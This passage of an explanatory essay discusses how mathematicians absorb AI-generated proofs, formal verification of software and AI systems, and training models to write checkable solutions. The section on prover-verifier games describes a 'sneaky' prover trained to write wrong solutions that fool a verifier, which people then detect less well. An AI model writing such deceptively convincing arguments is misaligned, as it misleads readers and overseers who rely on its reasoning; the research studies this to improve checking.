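In the last stage, mathematicians find the theorem's natural level of generality, connect it to related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Textbooks then present that version. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable.

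Mathematicians used to be able to reward the first stage and mostly get the others too, because a person who solved a hard problem usually understood the solution and taught it to others. AI breaks this connection because it speeds up the first two stages most, so verified proofs accumulate faster than people can absorb them. Tao wants less prestige for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and work on the standard theory. The Harvard summit recommends the same shift in hiring and promotion, and specifically mentions turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics.

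Tao thinks polished writing is not enough. When a human author struggles with a step, the text often shows it, perhaps through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to slow down. AI-written proofs can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao found Jean Bourgain's papers very frustrating, but he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through them. This is a plausible account of how experts learn, but Tao's only evidence is this personal example.

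Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes rewarding what he calls a "motivated explanation", which answers the question "how would you think of that?" (*If math is more than proof*, 2026). Such an explanation must establish the problem a definition solves before introducing the definition, whereas a proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere. The explanation may also start from a wrong idea and correct it, which a proof cannot do. A reader can judge a motivated explanation by checking whether it is clear where each new idea came from.

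By this standard, the explanation of the Jacobian counterexample on Tao's blog is good but unfinished, because it doesn't show where the substitution that leads to the cubic came from. Sanderson accepts that such judgements are less definite than a proof check, and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He also points out that motivated explanations already exist but get too little credit. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, and said that his Fields Medal had made him feel freer to do such work.

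Max Weinreich, whose essay led to the founding of the Association for Human Mathematics, doubts that digesting AI-generated results can become mathematicians' new job. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) expects checking a flood of AI papers to be boring rather than prestigious, and thinks companies will soon automate that too. He points out that Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample itself reported ideas that an AI system had generated. He compares mathematicians in this position to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice will win one game or draw both, but deserves no credit.

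This is a stronger objection to giving people credit for digestion than to digestion itself. Readers of Tao's post can check the cubic and learn from it, whoever found it. Weinreich would reply that people understand best what they have written themselves, so they lose something when AI writes the explanation too. He therefore suggests that journals certify understanding, so that any mathematician who could explain a paper as well as its author could become its co-owner, even years after publication. He admits that this would take an immense amount of time, since a full explanation of one paper can fill a graduate course.

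*Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 workshop in Leiden where some participants were glad to leave tedious proof writing to computers, while others thought this work might be an essential part of the craft. Participants also disagreed about whether formal proofs should have a larger role. OpenAI has promised better exposition in its future papers. Tao assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and notes that it should then also get considerably better at explaining proofs. The person testing a 100-digit number only needs to know that the theorem has been checked. AI explanations may soon be enough for many people who want to adapt a method, but they cannot complete Tao's fourth stage, which requires other mathematicians to absorb the ideas.

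### Proofs about software and AI systems

People usually want a proof about a program only to establish that the program works. A machine-checked proof can serve this purpose even if nobody reads it, but what it guarantees depends on the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

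A program also depends on things outside the proof. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in unverified code connecting the systems to their surroundings, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The proofs had removed the errors they covered, and the remaining bugs were in parts the proofs assumed were correct.

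David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

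For example, an AI system might control an insulin pump. The world model gives the range of effects each dose could have on a patient's blood sugar, and the specification is that blood sugar never falls dangerously low. A certificate could cover every dose the system might choose. But if the model leaves out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, the patient could still collapse. And a pump that never delivers insulin satisfies the specification, though it could kill the patient.

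Critics doubt that anyone can model the most important risks well enough. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that systems such as the human body are too complex to model accurately enough for strong guarantees. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that the actual machine follows the design, so someone has to inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by allowing guarantees that only limit the probability of harm, and cautious models that cover a range of possible behaviour instead of making exact predictions. Such models help if the range is wide enough, but the certificate cannot show that it is.

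Under the proposal, much as in Palomar, people examine the model and the specification, and machines handle the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read only a two-line definition that builds on a well-used library. The classification of finite simple groups needed 5,600 lines of definitions, and apparently nobody has carefully checked some of them. A useful model of a city or a disease could be far longer. The approach is therefore most promising for things people have designed precisely, such as cryptographic software and computer chips.

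### Training models to write checkable solutions

Most AI answers have no formal specification, so a reader has to judge an informal argument. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a language model to write arguments that weaker checkers can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* describes a game with a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated these steps:

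1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The new solutions become training examples for the next verifier, which has to learn to resist the sneaky prover's tricks.

For comparison, they also trained a model only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow, and people checking them under a time limit made nearly twice as many mistakes as they had with solutions from before the training. The helpful prover's solutions stayed about as easy to check, but its accuracy improved only about half as much. The researchers call this lost accuracy a legibility tax.

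People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, even though only the small verifier had taken part in it. But they got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. A convincing argument is therefore good evidence only if the reader knows its writer was trained to help. The experiment also used easy problems with known answers, unlike research mathematics.

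*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the tax with two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check, while keeping the same answer. Similarly, readable versions of the Riemann proof came after the proof itself.

When a problem has an exact check, a model can give a checkable proof of its answer, which is much stronger than a convincing argument. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is that 6 divides both and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must therefore also divide 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. The best version gave a valid proof about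 96% of the time. Users can check each proof and discard the answers that fail, so they don't have to trust the model.

### What to ask before relying on an unread proof

A survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, separates the question of whether a kernel accepted a proof from whether the statement is faithful, whether the result is new and how someone obtained it. Different users need different answers, but these questions cover most cases:

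1. **What exactly did the program check?** Read the formal statement and its definitions, or find an expert who has. For software, also list what the proof assumes about the hardware, the users and the surroundings.
2. **Who has repeated the check?** Look for a run by someone unconnected with the author, a second kernel and a list of the axioms. If there is no formal proof, treat the result as an unrefereed paper.
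3. **Is the statement enough?** Anyone who needs a bound or a method from inside the proof has to find it in the code, or have someone check the written version.
4. **Who will answer questions and keep the code working?** A company's name on a paper doesn't identify a person who understands it.
5. **What happens if it is wrong?** A mathematician can withdraw a paper that relied on a false theorem. The maker of an insulin pump also needs clinical tests, an alarm and a way to switch the pump off, however good the certificate is.
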